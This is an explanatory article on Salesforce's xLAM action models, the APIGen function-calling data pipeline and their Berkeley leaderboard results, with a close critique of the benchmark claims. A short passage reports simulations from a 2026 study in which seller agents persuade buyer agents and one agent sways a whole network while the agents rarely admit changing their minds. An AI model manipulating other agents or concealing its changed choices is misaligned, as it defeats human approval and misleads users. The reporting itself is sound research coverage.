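# Salesforce's xLAM action models and the APIGen function-calling data

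## Function calling and Savarese's case for large action models

xLAM is a family of language models that Salesforce AI Research trained to call software functions, so that they can make the decisions inside AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions). Salesforce sells customer relationship management software, or CRM: the systems in which companies keep their records of customers, sales and support cases. APIGen is the pipeline that the same research group built to generate and check training examples for such models.

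The group presented APIGen in June 2024 and released two small models, xLAM-1B and xLAM-7B, the following month. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) described the full family in *xLAM* that September and said they aimed to build better open models for autonomous agents. In April 2025 a second pipeline, APIGen-MT, and a second generation of models, xLAM-2, extended the work to longer conversations. "LAM" stands for large action model, a term that Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, had used since 2023.

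### How a function call works

A language model produces text, so it cannot look up today's weather or cancel an order on its own. Function calling gives it a fixed format for requesting such actions, which other software then carries out.

Suppose a user asks an assistant for the weather in Oslo, in Celsius. Along with the question, the developer's software sends the model a description of each function available to it. A simplified description, in the plain-text data notation JSON, might look like this:

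```json
{
  "name": "get_weather",
  "description": "Current weather for a city",
  "parameters": {
    "city": {"type": "string", "required": true},
    "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
  }
}
```

A model with this skill responds with a function name and arguments instead of a sentence:

```json
{"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}
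```

So far the model has only written a line of text. The surrounding software reads the line, checks it, and sends a request to the weather service's API, the documented interface through which one program requests data or an action from another. The service returns, for example, a temperature of 4 and the word "rain". The software adds this result to the model's input, and the model writes the user an ordinary sentence saying that it is cold and wet in Oslo.

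The model generates the function call, and other software executes it. *Large Action Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a paper mostly from Microsoft, describes agents in general as running a loop in which the agent software collects information, prompts the model, interprets its output, executes the action and feeds back the result.

Because the model only proposes a call, the developer's software can reject it if it names a function that does not exist or leaves out the city. But if the user meant Oslo, Minnesota, and the model requests the weather for Oslo, Norway, the call is well formed, so the weather service answers it and nobody sees an error. In an order system, the same kind of mistake could cancel the wrong order. The natural place for a permission check is before execution, when the software can hold a call until a person approves it.

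Real requests are often less straightforward than the Oslo one. A question about the weather in both Oslo and Bergen needs two calls in one response, known as a parallel call. A question about share prices needs no call if only the weather function is available, and recognising this is known as relevance detection. Some requests leave out information the function requires. In an example from Salesforce's 2025 post *xLAM Enters Its Next Era*, a user wants to cancel an order for Jane Doe, and the agent has to ask which order and whether to issue a refund. This makes it a multi-turn task, meaning one that needs several exchanges.

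### Savarese's essay

Savarese made his case for action models in the Salesforce essay *Toward Actionable Generative AI*, which dates from 2023, most likely August or earlier. An interview with Savarese that Salesforce (2023) published on 16 August links to the essay and uses its vocabulary. This evidence isn't quite conclusive, because Salesforce edited the interview page in September 2024, and Little Miss Data's *Large Action Models*, a blog post from early 2024, dates the essay to "late 2023". Either way, the essay appeared before the term received a burst of publicity in January 2024.

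Savarese's central claim was that these systems represented as big a shift in AI as anything in the previous decade, including large language models (LLMs). He reasoned that, just as LLMs had made it possible to automate the writing of text, action models might soon make it possible to automate whole processes. He supported this forecast with imagined cases, and the essay contains no experiments.

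In Savarese's first example, a marketer asks for an email campaign for a new chocolate, with free shipping for the first 100 buyers and a personal message for each recipient. A language model could write the email, but the rest of the job requires customer data, product documents, a rule for counting the first 100 purchases, and software to send the emails. Savarese argues that text generation automates only parts of such a job, and that most of the manual effort goes into joining the parts.

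The second example is buying a used car. The buyer wants a roomy, safe sedan, preferably in a dark color, from 2014 or later, for no more than $28,000 and with fewer than 90,000 miles on it. The action model scans listings, reads reviews, and drops or flags a model year notorious for faulty transmissions. It then emails or texts dealers and private sellers, preferably saying that it is an AI. It might also tell the user's bank to draw up a loan. The user returns near the end to give final approval.

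Savarese also expected action models to work together. Several could each pursue their own goal while another coordinated them as a "chief of staff" reporting to a human. In the August interview he called this role a "director". Others might deal only with other agents, such as a dealership's agent that handles enquiries from car buyers' agents.

Savarese named adaptation as the core technical difficulty. The plan has to change if, for example, the car sells before the user can make an offer or the manufacturer issues a recall during the search. The model also has to judge when to interrupt the user. Asking too often cancels out the benefit of having an assistant, but asking too rarely allows serious side effects. His examples are deleting an important email and asking the user's bank for a loan the user did not want.

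That last example is hard to reconcile with the car story, in which the agent contacts the bank before the user gives final approval. Savarese insisted that even the most independent action models keep humans in the loop before "critical actions", because consistent behaviour could not yet be assumed and is harder to ensure when several models act together. But he did not define a critical action, so it is unclear whether asking a bank to prepare a loan counts, or only signing for it. Anyone who builds such a system has to decide for each function call whether it needs human approval.

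### From action models to bargaining agents

By September 2024 Savarese was writing less about distant prospects and more about products. In Salesforce's *The Rise of Large Action Models Heralds the Next Wave* (2024), he distinguished assistants, which adapt to one person, from agents, which a team or company shares, and said action models power the agents. He still wanted humans to decide how, when and why companies deploy agents, and he wanted every interaction with an AI clearly labelled. He left open the question of accountability, including who could reconstruct what happened if agents settled a disagreement among themselves and the outcome was bad.

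In spring 2025 Savarese emphasised reliability. Cybersecurity Dive reported his remarks at a media roundtable the day before Salesforce announced its new xLAM models. He called the intelligence of language models "jagged" and their performance "extremely unstable in terms of consistency", and said businesses would not want to deploy something like that. This was a frank admission from a company that sells agents, but it also supported the company's research programme, since Salesforce presented its specialised models as the more precise alternative.

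The most substantial follow-up was a post that Savarese co-wrote, published on 4 December 2026. *When Agents Meet* (Venkit, Wu and colleagues, 2026) opens with a car purchase very like the one in the 2023 essay. An assistant looks for a sedan under $35,000 and contacts three dealerships, each with its own sales agent. It then recommends a different car and offers to put down the deposit. This time the researchers had tested how such encounters between agents go.

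In one set of tests, buyer and seller agents negotiated ten terms of a vehicle purchase, including price, warranty, trade-in and delivery date. Agents given information about the other side's priorities could identify those priorities more than 70% of the time, but they used the knowledge poorly. Seller agents gave away the preferred models, colours and interiors, while final prices moved by less than $1,000. When sellers knew the buyer's priorities, they did worse, and the share of failed deals rose from 13% to 22%.

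A second set tested persuasion with pictures across 450 scenarios and six models that can process images. Adding product photos or community-style posts made sales pitches about 17% more effective than text alone. In a third set, the team ran 4,400 simulations of small social networks of agents and found that a single persuasive agent could shift a whole network. The agents acknowledged changing their minds in fewer than 0.2% of their messages, though separate probes showed that their choices had changed.

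These results come from simulations. One of the main figures is for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and an artificial social feed differs considerably from a procurement department. The results are still directly relevant to the human approval that Savarese proposed as a safeguard in 2023. In the opening scenario, the assistant does ask for approval before paying the deposit, but the user can't see that a dealer's agent persuaded it to choose another car. Venkit and colleagues recommend that companies monitor what information reaches their agents and check the decisions that follow, because auditing chat logs is not enough.

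### What counts as a large action model

The meaning of "large action model" has changed, even within Salesforce. In his 2023 essay, Savarese applied the term to agents, meaning language models together with the tools and data that let them act. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Salesforce's xLAM launch post of 6 September 2024, used it for the model inside the agent, "a specialized subset" of language models that generates actions, commonly through function calling. The plainest definition comes from a 2025 conference talk by two of the Salesforce researchers, Zhu and Liu, who described action models as LLMs trained for actions. The company's 2025 post adds that action models are compact, which is odd because Salesforce recommends the largest models in both xLAM generations to people with extensive computing resources.

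The essay has also changed. Salesforce's current version, *What Are Large Action Models (LAMs)?*, is published under Savarese's name and adds a definition of LAMs as a type of generative AI that can perform specific actions in response to user queries. That definition would include an ordinary chatbot with a search function.

Wang and colleagues define action models much more broadly than the xLAM launch post does. Under their definition, an action model may call an API, click buttons in a graphical interface, move a robot, write code or invoke another AI agent. Their case study is an agent that operates Windows applications. xLAM would count as an action model under this definition, though it acts only by calling APIs.

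A third usage made the term famous. In January 2024 the start-up Rabbit launched a handheld assistant, the r1, and advertised a "large action model" that learned to use apps from their screens. Little Miss Data explained at the time that this was attractive because many consumer apps have no API that matches the functions on screen, so an agent that depends on API calls cannot reach them. Rabbit's model was meant to avoid the need for APIs, while Salesforce's models are mainly meant to call them well. Little Miss Data also noted that the industry had not agreed on the term and that it might end up meaning any language model that can act. In *Large Action Models*, an analyst's overview updated in July 2026, Dilmegani still found it hard to separate hype from reality and settled on roughly Salesforce's definition.

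The main objection to the label "large action model" is that it treats a skill as a separate kind of model. General-purpose models call functions too. OpenAI added function calling to its GPT models in June 2023, at about the time Savarese was writing. Salesforce unintentionally concedes the point in its launch post, which celebrates xLAM-7B for beating GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on a function-calling test. That comparison makes sense only if all three models can call functions. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference between an LLM and a LAM with a shopper who wants a jacket. Their LLM can only write a plan for buying it, while their LAM completes the purchase on the website. But the LAM needs agent software to do so, and a general model with the same software can also place the order. By late 2026 companies routinely sold general-purpose models as agents.

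xLAM models differ from other language models in their training data. They work the same way, predicting a function call one token at a time, although Salesforce contrasts language models, which predict the next word, with action models, which "predict and perform" the next action.

The better reply to the objection is about cost, and it doesn't depend on action models being a new kind of model. A support desk may make millions of simple calls, most of them to the same few dozen functions, and has little use for a model's other abilities. Salesforce claims that its smaller models cost less, respond faster and use less energy, and the smallest xLAM models can run on a phone or laptop. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the company's explanation at the launch that larger models also have to be able to converse and summarise, which a tool-calling model can do without. Wang and colleagues similarly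 argue that a narrower range of tasks lets a smaller model match a general one within its domain.

This is a respectable engineering argument, and Salesforce has kept acting on it. In September 2026 it introduced Koa, a model for multistep CRM work that builds on Nvidia's Nemotron models. *Salesforce debuts Koa, a specialized model built to reason about CRM data* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company trained Koa on synthetic examples of business workflows from 14 industries. In Salesforce's own tests, Koa matched or beat several leading general models on CRM tasks, with three times fewer errors. LeMagIT's *Koa* (2026) adds that Salesforce AI Research trained the model with Nvidia's help and fairly limited resources. A vendor's test of its own product in its own domain is weak evidence about general models, but it does test the right claim, that specialised training improves accuracy on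 a known set of tasks. Whether it does so for xLAM depends on how one measures a function call.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard scores a call

The measure Salesforce cites most often is the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in February 2024. Its first version, V1, had about 2,000 test items, each pairing a request with one or more function descriptions. V1 used three methods to score responses.

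Most items test the structure of the call. The scoring program parses the model's output into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the parts of the call, and compares those parts with a list of acceptable answers. For the Oslo question, it would check that the function is `get_weather`, the required city is present, and each value has the right type and is among those allowed. "Oslo" and "Oslo, Norway" might both pass, but a temperature unit that the function does not accept would fail. The program does not execute the call, so the check is quick and gives the same result every time, but it can reject a reasonable answer that is missing from the list.

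For other items, the program executes the call and compares the result with the expected one. This is closer to what a user cares about, since two differently written calls can return the same result. It is also more fragile, because live services change. A call for the current temperature in Oslo, for example, can return a different value from the one recorded earlier.

The remaining items test relevance detection by giving the model functions that cannot serve the request, and the model passes by making no call. Without these items, a model that always called something would score too high. The items that need a call range from one function and one call to several functions and several parallel calls.

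V2, in August 2024, added more than 2,000 items drawn from real users' requests and functions. These are messier than the Berkeley team's own items and were less likely to have appeared in models' training data. V3 followed in September 2024 with multi-turn tasks. Because a model can reach the correct result by several routes, the program compares the state of a simulated system after each turn with the correct state (whether the right file is in the right folder, for example). It also checks that the model made the calls needed to obtain the information the user asked for. Some V3 tasks withhold a required detail until a later turn, and the model should ask for it before proceeding. These tasks test a simplified form of the judgement Savarese described in 2023, one that a program can score.

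V4, from July 2025, added multi-step web searches, tests of whether a model can store information and retrieve it later, and a check of how much its accuracy depends on prompt format. The Berkeley team also changed the weights, so the new search and memory tasks make up 40% of the overall score, multi-turn tasks 30%, and V1's single-turn calls, V2's single-turn calls and relevance detection 10% each. The launch-post ranking of xLAM comes from V1, which tested only single-turn calls and relevance detection.

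## APIGen, the 2024 pipeline for checked function-calling data

The first xLAM models owed their leaderboard scores largely to their training data. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang et al., 2024) argued that poor data was holding function-calling models back. Most existing training sets were static and had not been rigorously checked. Two public collections, ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, relied on ChatGPT to write function descriptions. Two strong open models, NexusRaven and Gorilla OpenFunctions-v2, had no publicly released training data. The Salesforce team also worried about narrow coverage, since a model trained mainly on restaurant bookings may struggle with requests for stock prices.

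APIGen takes advantage of the fact that a program can run a function call and check the result, which it can't do with a paragraph of advice from a chat. A language model can therefore write training examples cheaply, and software can throw out many of the bad ones.

### Functions, samplers and request types

The team started with ToolBench's list of 16,464 web APIs from RapidAPI Hub, a marketplace for APIs. They removed APIs with garbled documentation and those that take no parameters, which would have made the task too easy. They sent test requests to the rest and dropped any that timed out or returned an error, which left 3,539. The team then rewrote unusable descriptions, added 134 Python functions for subjects such as mathematics and finance, and merged overlapping categories. The resulting library had 3,673 functions in 21 categories.

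To create examples, APIGen samples one or more functions from this library, a few existing examples for a language model to imitate, and a prompt template. The templates vary in style, and some lead to ambiguous or misspelled requests. The model then writes several pairs in one response, each with a user's request and the matching function calls. Pairs that pass every check join the pool of examples that later prompts draw on.

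The requests fall into four types:

- **Simple:** the model has one function and needs to call it once.
- **Multiple:** the model has several functions and must choose the right one.
- **Parallel:** the request needs parallel calls, like the earlier question about Oslo and Bergen.
- **Parallel multiple:** the model has several functions and may need to call each of them more than once.

As far as Liu and colleagues knew, no one had previously released a large, high-quality training set with parallel calls.

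### One request through three checks

Take the team's own illustration of a parallel request, for the weather in Palo Alto and Paris. If the available function is `get_weather`, the model should write two calls:

```json
[
  {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Palo Alto"}},
  {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Paris"}}
]
```

The format check comes first. A program confirms that the output is valid JSON with the expected fields, and that every function and argument appears in the description the model received. If the model had added `"country": "France"` to the second call, but `get_weather` had no `country` argument, the program would discard the example.

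The pipeline then runs both calls in the execution check. If the model had put the postcode 94301 in the `city` field, the example would pass the format check because the field exists, but a service that looks up cities by name would return an error. A timeout also counts as a failure, so the pipeline can lose a good example because a server was slow.

The semantic check is meant to catch calls that run but don't do what the user wanted. If the model had written only the Palo Alto call, the service would have returned a real temperature but nothing about Paris. A second language model receives the request, the available functions, the calls and their results, and passes or rejects the example. Its instructions are to reject examples in which the number of calls doesn't match the user's intentions.

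A language model can miss errors when it checks examples. Argilla's *Create Function-Calling datasets with APIGen*, a guide to an independent reimplementation of the pipeline, shows a real case in which the request concerns an object that starts at rest and accelerates at 9.8 m/s² for 10 seconds. The final velocity should be 98 metres per second, but the function returned 9.8, and the checking model passed the example without comment.

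A dataset like Salesforce's would not include the wrong result, because its records contain the request, the functions and the calls but no results. But the sample call also puts numbers in quotation marks, which makes them text, although the function description specifies numbers. That mistake would be included in the training data. Argilla used the same model to write and judge its examples, which may have contributed to such errors. It also had to write its own sample functions, because Salesforce had not shared its API data. Outsiders can read all the released examples, but they can't easily repeat the execution check.

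### How many examples survived

The team aimed for 40,000 examples from each of four open-weight language models, two made by the Chinese company DeepSeek and two by the French company Mistral AI.

| Generator | Kept | Failed format | Failed execution | Failed semantic | Share kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat | 33,659 | 817 | 3,359 | 2,165 | 84.15% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 26,384 | 1,680 | 5,073 | 6,863 | 65.96% |
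| Mixtral-8x7B | 15,385 | 3,311 | 12,341 | 7,963 | 38.46% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 13,769 | 4,311 | 15,496 | 6,424 | 34.42% |

The figures for Mixtral-8x7B add up to 39,000, but the team calculated the model's pass rate from 40,000, an unimportant discrepancy.

The two weaker generators often produced calls that did not run. DeepSeek-Coder-33B lost more examples at the execution check than passed all three checks. For three generators, the first two checks removed most of the bad data, which Liu and colleagues described as typical. For Mixtral-8x22B, the semantic check removed 6,863 examples that had passed the execution check, slightly more than the other two checks removed combined.

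Salesforce released only examples from the two strongest generators, which together produced 60,043 that passed the checks. The released dataset, xlam-function-calling-60k, contains 60,000. DeepSeek-V2-Chat wrote 33,659 of them, according to *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025), a study that used the data for reinforcement learning. The team therefore seems to have left out 43 examples from Mixtral, the other generator.

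Three human evaluators then inspected 600 of the released examples and found problems in 28 (4.7%), such as inaccurate argument values or more calls than expected. Allowing for sampling error, the full dataset probably contains between 2,000 and 4,000 faulty examples by the same standard. This is a good result for synthetic data, but the evaluators looked only at examples that had passed the checks, so we can't tell how many good ones were rejected. The preprint's abstract described the three checks as "ensuring" reliability. In the NeurIPS version, Liu and colleagues changed the word to "improving", which fits the evidence better.

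To test whether the filtering mattered, the team put examples that had failed the semantic check or execution back into the training data. Scores on BFCL fell, especially for the smaller of the two models they trained. This drop is the most direct evidence that the checks were useful, since the training sets had grown and a shortage of data can't explain it.

### The leaderboard of 15 June 2024

The team fine-tuned two small DeepSeek-Coder models on APIGen data and named them xLAM-1B and xLAM-7B, after their approximate size in billions of parameters. They tested both on the first version of BFCL. Liu and colleagues reported these overall scores, among others. The last column converts each score into a number of correct answers, using the total of 1,700 test items given in IBM's paper *Granite-Function Calling Model* (Abdelaziz, Basu and colleagues, 2024).

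| Rank | Model | Score | Correct answers |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | GPT-4 (January 2024 preview, prompted) | 88.00% | 1,496 |
| 6 | xLAM-7B | 85.65% | 1,456 |
| 7 | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024, prompted) | 85.59% | 1,455 |
| 10 | Llama 3 70B (prompted) | 83.88% | 1,426 |
| 11 | GPT-4o (function-calling mode) | 82.94% | 1,410 |
| 24 | xLAM-1B | 74.41% | 1,265 |
| 25 | Claude 3 Haiku (prompted) | 74.29% | 1,263 |
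| 33 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (function-calling mode) | 63.88% | 1,086 |
| 45 | DeepSeek-Coder 7B, the base of xLAM-7B (prompted) | 40.41% | 687 |

Training raised the 7B model's score 45 points above the base model's, a gain too large to be chance. On structural tests of parallel multiple requests, the score rose from 28.5% to 87.5%. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the required output format, since the base model worked from a prompt instead of a trained function-calling mode.

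The exact ranks mean much less, since sixth place was one correct answer ahead of seventh. Liu and colleagues count 2,000 test items. If all of them count equally, a model with 85% accuracy has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. With 1,700 items, the standard error is nearly 0.9 points.

Comparing two models combines the uncertainty in both scores. If their errors were independent, the difference would need to be about 2.4 points to stand out clearly from chance. By that standard, the test could not reliably separate xLAM-7B from any model between first and tenth place, though xLAM-7B led GPT-4o by slightly more than that margin. An item-by-item comparison could be more precise because all the models answered the same questions, but it would still not make a lead of one answer meaningful.

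It is also unclear whether xLAM-7B was on the public leaderboard that day. Salesforce didn't release the models until July, and Abdelaziz and colleagues' list of BFCL's top models as of 25 June doesn't include xLAM-7B. The Salesforce team may have added its own score to the public ranking.

### Training for the test's categories

Liu and colleagues openly modelled their four request types on BFCL's categories, and its executable tests inspired them to add Python functions. BFCL also tests relevance detection, so they made 8,000 extra examples to cover this by removing a needed function or a required parameter from existing examples. The correct answer was then an empty call or a short explanation of why the model could not help.

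Those extra examples probably had a large effect on some of the comparisons. BFCL had 240 relevance items, and GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 5 of them right because it nearly always called a function. xLAM-1B got 173 right, which accounts for 168 of its overall lead of 179 correct answers. The two models were almost level on the items that required a call. Claude 3 Haiku did considerably better than xLAM-1B on those items and fell behind only because of relevance detection. By contrast, relevance items contributed only 56 of the 769 correct answers that xLAM-7B gained over its base model.

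Salesforce built the APIGen training data around BFCL's categories. This is a legitimate way to train a model, and knowing when not to call a function is a useful skill to teach. The results show that APIGen data prepares a model well for the kinds of requests in BFCL, but they are weaker evidence that a 7B model matches GPT-4 at function calling in general, because the data was designed around the test.

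Two models with the same BFCL score can perform very differently on other tests. Gorilla OpenFunctions-v2 and IBM's Granite model both scored 84.71% on BFCL, but Abdelaziz and colleagues pointed out that Gorilla's developers had trained it on data similar to the test. When Abdelaziz's team tried both models on four other test sets, which required models to identify the right functions, Gorilla averaged 0.44 and Granite averaged 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. IBM had an interest in this comparison, and Gorilla's weakness doesn't prove that xLAM has the same one.

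Direct copying of test material seems to be a minor issue. *ToolFlow* (2024) reports a comparison of an xLAM training set with the functions in BFCL, which flagged 0.7% of functions for exact wording and 5.2% for close similarity of meaning. The figures for the paper's own dataset were 0.2% and 2.9%.

*Hammer* (2024) reports a test that gives more reason for concern. The researchers replaced the function and parameter names in another benchmark, Seal-Tools, with random strings. xLAM-1B's accuracy dropped sharply, even though the descriptions still contained all the information a model needed. The model had evidently learned to rely on names, which is risky in a company whose internal software has functions with names like `proc_17b`. The researchers' own model, trained to resist this problem, lost much less accuracy.

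### Audits and later use of the dataset

The most thorough outside examination is *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, by Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026). They were promoting a rival method of generating data, but removed the dataset labels before annotators scored 100 examples from each source. The annotators judged whether each request was specific and coherent, whether the available functions could satisfy it, and whether the argument values matched it. APIGen averaged 0.797 and ToolACE, another synthetic dataset, averaged 0.902, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap.

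The lower score doesn't contradict Salesforce's figure of 95.3%, because the two groups applied different standards. Liu and colleagues give the example of a parallel request for the sum of all multiples of 3 and 5 up to 1,000 and the product of the first five prime numbers. The calls are correct, so the example would probably satisfy Salesforce's evaluators, but an annotator asked whether the two halves belong together might well mark it down.

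Greenstein and colleagues also found less variety in APIGen's wording and argument values than in their own data. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a general model from Meta, separately on about 1,800 examples each from APIGen, ToolACE and their own data, and tested each version on part of BFCL. The model scored 38.3% before fine-tuning, 77.1% with APIGen data, 77.8% with ToolACE data and 85.2% with their own data.

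This independently confirms that APIGen examples teach function calling, even in small numbers and to a different base model. Nearly half of the improvement came from relevance detection, where the model's score rose from 1.3% to 97.5%. The experiment also suggests that APIGen's checks give it no special advantage, since ToolACE did about as well and more varied data did better. On the rival team's own, harder examples, the APIGen-trained model scored only 48.8%. The samples were too small to show how the full datasets would compare.

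Other researchers have kept using the 60,000 examples. They make up most of the single-turn training data for *Switchcraft* (2026), a system that chooses which model should handle a request. NVIDIA's NeMo training software includes code for loading the dataset. *AutoDataBench* (2026) uses the dataset to test data repair. It builds about 40,000 examples from it, deliberately corrupts some, and has language models clean up the result and select a training set.

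*Small Models, Big Tasks* (2025) used 55,000 examples for fine-tuning and the other 5,000 for testing, so the test set has the same flaws as the rest of the dataset. By Salesforce's own figure for the error rate, more than 200 of the 5,000 reference answers would be wrong, and a model could lose marks for answering those questions correctly.

The biggest limitation of the 2024 pipeline is that it produces only single-turn examples, in which the user makes one complete request and the model responds with its calls. The model never has to ask which order the user wants to cancel, use the result of one call in the next, or recover when a service returns an error. Patil, Mao and colleagues reported in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and decisions over many steps. Liu and colleagues had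 named multi-turn interactions as future work, and Salesforce addressed them in *APIGen-MT* (2025).

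## The 2024 xLAM models, their benchmark results and their licences

Salesforce had started collecting multi-turn examples before APIGen existed. For *AgentOhana*, a paper from February 2024, the company's researchers gathered trajectories (full records of tasks, with every message, function call and result) from ten environments, including a simulated online shop, questions that require searching Wikipedia, and the web APIs of ToolBench. They converted the records to one format and kept about 42,600 after filtering.

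On 18 March 2024 Salesforce released xLAM-v0.1, built by fine-tuning Mistral AI's Mixtral-8x7B on such data. In the simulated shop, the model outscored a 2023 version of GPT-4 in five of six agent set-ups, but on the Wikipedia questions GPT-4 scored higher in all five. On MINT-Bench, a test of reasoning, coding and decisions over several steps, xLAM-v0.1 solved 44% of the tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-4.

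Two function-calling models followed in July and three general models in September. Zhang and colleagues described all five in the September paper.

| Model | Base model | Parameters | Longest input (tokens) | Released | Purpose |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| xLAM-1b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 1.35 billion | 16,000 | 17 July | Function calling |
| xLAM-7b-fc-r | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | 6.91 billion | 4,000 | 17 July | Function calling |
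| xLAM-7b-r | Mistral 7B | 7.24 billion | 32,000 | 5 September | General agent tasks |
| xLAM-8x7b-r | Mixtral 8x7B | 46.7 billion | 32,000 | 5 September | General agent tasks |
| xLAM-8x22b-r | Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 64,000 | 5 September | General agent tasks |

The two largest xLAM models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so run faster than their total size suggests. In the names, "fc" stands for function calling and "r" for research release. Two models share the size 7B, but Salesforce counted four models in its September announcement and listed a single "xLAM-7B", which causes confusion.

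### Training on one common format

Public agent datasets store the same kinds of information in different ways, so Zhang's team first converted them to a common format. Each record contains the task instructions, the available functions, the required output format, any worked examples, the user's request and a list of steps. For the earlier question about Oslo, one step might look like this:

```json
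{
  "thought": "The user wants the current weather in Oslo.",
  "tool_calls": [
    {"name": "get_weather", "arguments": {"city": "Oslo", "unit": "celsius"}}
  ],
  "next_observation": {"temperature": 4, "conditions": "rain"},
  "user_input": "And in Bergen?"
}
```

A step holds the model's output, the result from the service and the user's next message, so a list of steps can record a long conversation. If the model's output is only a question, the list of calls is empty.

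Once every record had the same fields, software could vary the records automatically. The team shuffled the list of functions, the details within each function's description and the sections of the prompt so that the model would not depend on a particular order. It also varied the markers between sections and prepared 15 output formats, including JSON, XML and plain text. Language models reworded the task instructions, and the team checked that a model could still produce the correct calls from the new wording. None of these changes renamed the functions, which is the kind of change that hurt xLAM-1B in the *Hammer* test.

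The common format also made errors easier to find. Besides the mistakes that APIGen's format check catches, a program could flag a list written as a string, and converting the value usually fixed the problem. Invented values were harder to detect because the call looks normal. For example, a user might ask to cancel an order without giving its number, yet the recorded call contains one. The team used language models to compare each argument with the request and the earlier steps. It also had models rate the reasoning in the trajectories, and people checked a sample of the ratings.

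Salesforce trained the general models on the cleaned agent data, APIGen's synthetic examples and ordinary instruction data, which made up 20% to 30% of the total. For the two function-calling models, half of the training data came from the synthetic function-calling set and the rest from the other tasks.

Training had two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the recorded response to each prompt. The team then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, DPO minimises

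−log σ(β[log(π(p)/π₀(p)) − log(π(r)/π₀(r))])

Here π(p) and π(r) are the probabilities the model assigns to the preferred and rejected responses, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities before this stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The value falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The team obtained rejected responses by having weaker models write and rate answers, and people checked a sample.

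The team used LoRA in both stages for the 8x22B model. LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, which helps a model keep its existing abilities.

### First place on BFCL V2

On 3 September 2024, the largest xLAM model led the second version of the Berkeley leaderboard, which includes requests from real users. The table lists the xLAM scores alongside those of GPT-4 and the two Mixtral base models.

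| Rank | Model | Score |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | xLAM-8x22b-r | 87.31% |
| 2 | GPT-4 (January 2024 preview, prompted) | 85.79% |
| 6 | xLAM-8x7b-r | 83.38% |
| 14 | xLAM-7b-r | 80.33% |
| 17 | xLAM-7b-fc-r | 80.18% |
| 21 | Mixtral 8x22B (prompted) | 79.14% |
| 32 | xLAM-1b-fc-r | 75.43% |
| 53 | Mixtral 8x7B (prompted) | 60.82% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that they trained all their models before Berkeley released the new user data. The models can't have memorised those items, so this result is stronger evidence than the June ranking on V1. Fine-tuning raised the 8x7B model's score 23 points above its base model's, but the 8x22B model gained only 8 points.

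xLAM's 1.52-point lead over GPT-4 is less solid than it might seem. The overall scores equal the plain average of ten category scores, so a small category counts as much as a large one. In two categories of parallel calls that the program executes, xLAM's scores correspond to 46 correct answers out of 50 and 34 out of 40, against 41 and 32 for GPT-4. Those seven extra correct answers added 1.5 points to xLAM's overall lead.

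Another 1.36 points of xLAM's lead came from requests that none of the available functions could handle. xLAM correctly made no call in 75% of these cases and GPT-4 in 61%. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.34 points over the other seven categories combined. On structural tests of a single call, for instance, GPT-4 scored 78.8% and xLAM 72.8%. The ranking therefore doesn't show that xLAM wrote calls more accurately.

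Zhang and colleagues stress that the smallest model, xLAM-1b-fc-r, beat Claude 3 Opus, but this comparison uses Claude's score of 61.89% in function-calling mode. Claude scored 80.88% when it received the functions in an ordinary prompt, five points more than xLAM-1b-fc-r.

The 7B function-calling model fell further behind GPT-4 when the leaderboard moved from V1 to V2. Salesforce had reported 88.24% and third place for it on 18 July, when the leaderboard still used V1. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, but gaps to the same rival are more informative. xLAM-7B was 2.4 points behind the January 2024 version of GPT-4 in June and 5.6 points behind in September. The 1B model's gap narrowed from 13.6 points to 10.4, so the 7B model's wider gap does not show a general weakness in models trained on APIGen data. Salesforce may also have retrained both models between June and July, since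 their V1 scores rose by 2.6 and 4.5 points.

The specialised 7B model did no better than the general model of about the same size. The two started from different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of specialisation, but it does not support the idea that a model must specialise in function calling to do it well.

### Shopping and information tasks

Zhang and colleagues also tested agents on tasks that take several steps. In Webshop, an agent has to find and buy a product that fits a description, such as a long-lasting perfume for under $40. In ToolQuery, it uses functions to answer questions about weather, films and academic research. ToolQuery-Unified has the same tasks, but its prompt and the answers it requires follow xLAM's own training format.

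| Model | Webshop | ToolQuery | ToolQuery-Unified |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| xLAM-7b-r | 0.414 | 0.550 | 0.466 |
| xLAM-8x7b-r | 0.410 | 0.683 | 0.533 |
| xLAM-8x22b-r | 0.390 | 0.683 | 0.733 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 0.375 | 0.750 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.323 | 0.633 | 0.366 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.383 | 0.400 | not given |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.222 | 0.167 | not given |

The smallest of the three general models scored highest on Webshop, but the test has only about 250 tasks. Each score has a standard error of roughly 3 percentage points, so the order of the xLAM models and their lead over GPT-4 could easily be due to chance. The 8x22B model beat its base model by less than one point. Webshop was also one of AgentOhana's data sources, while Zhang and colleagues describe ToolQuery as unseen.

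ToolQuery is therefore the better test of how well the training carries over. The 8x7B model solved 41 of the 60 tasks, compared with 10 for its base model and 45 for GPT-4. That is a large improvement over the base model, even on such a small test.

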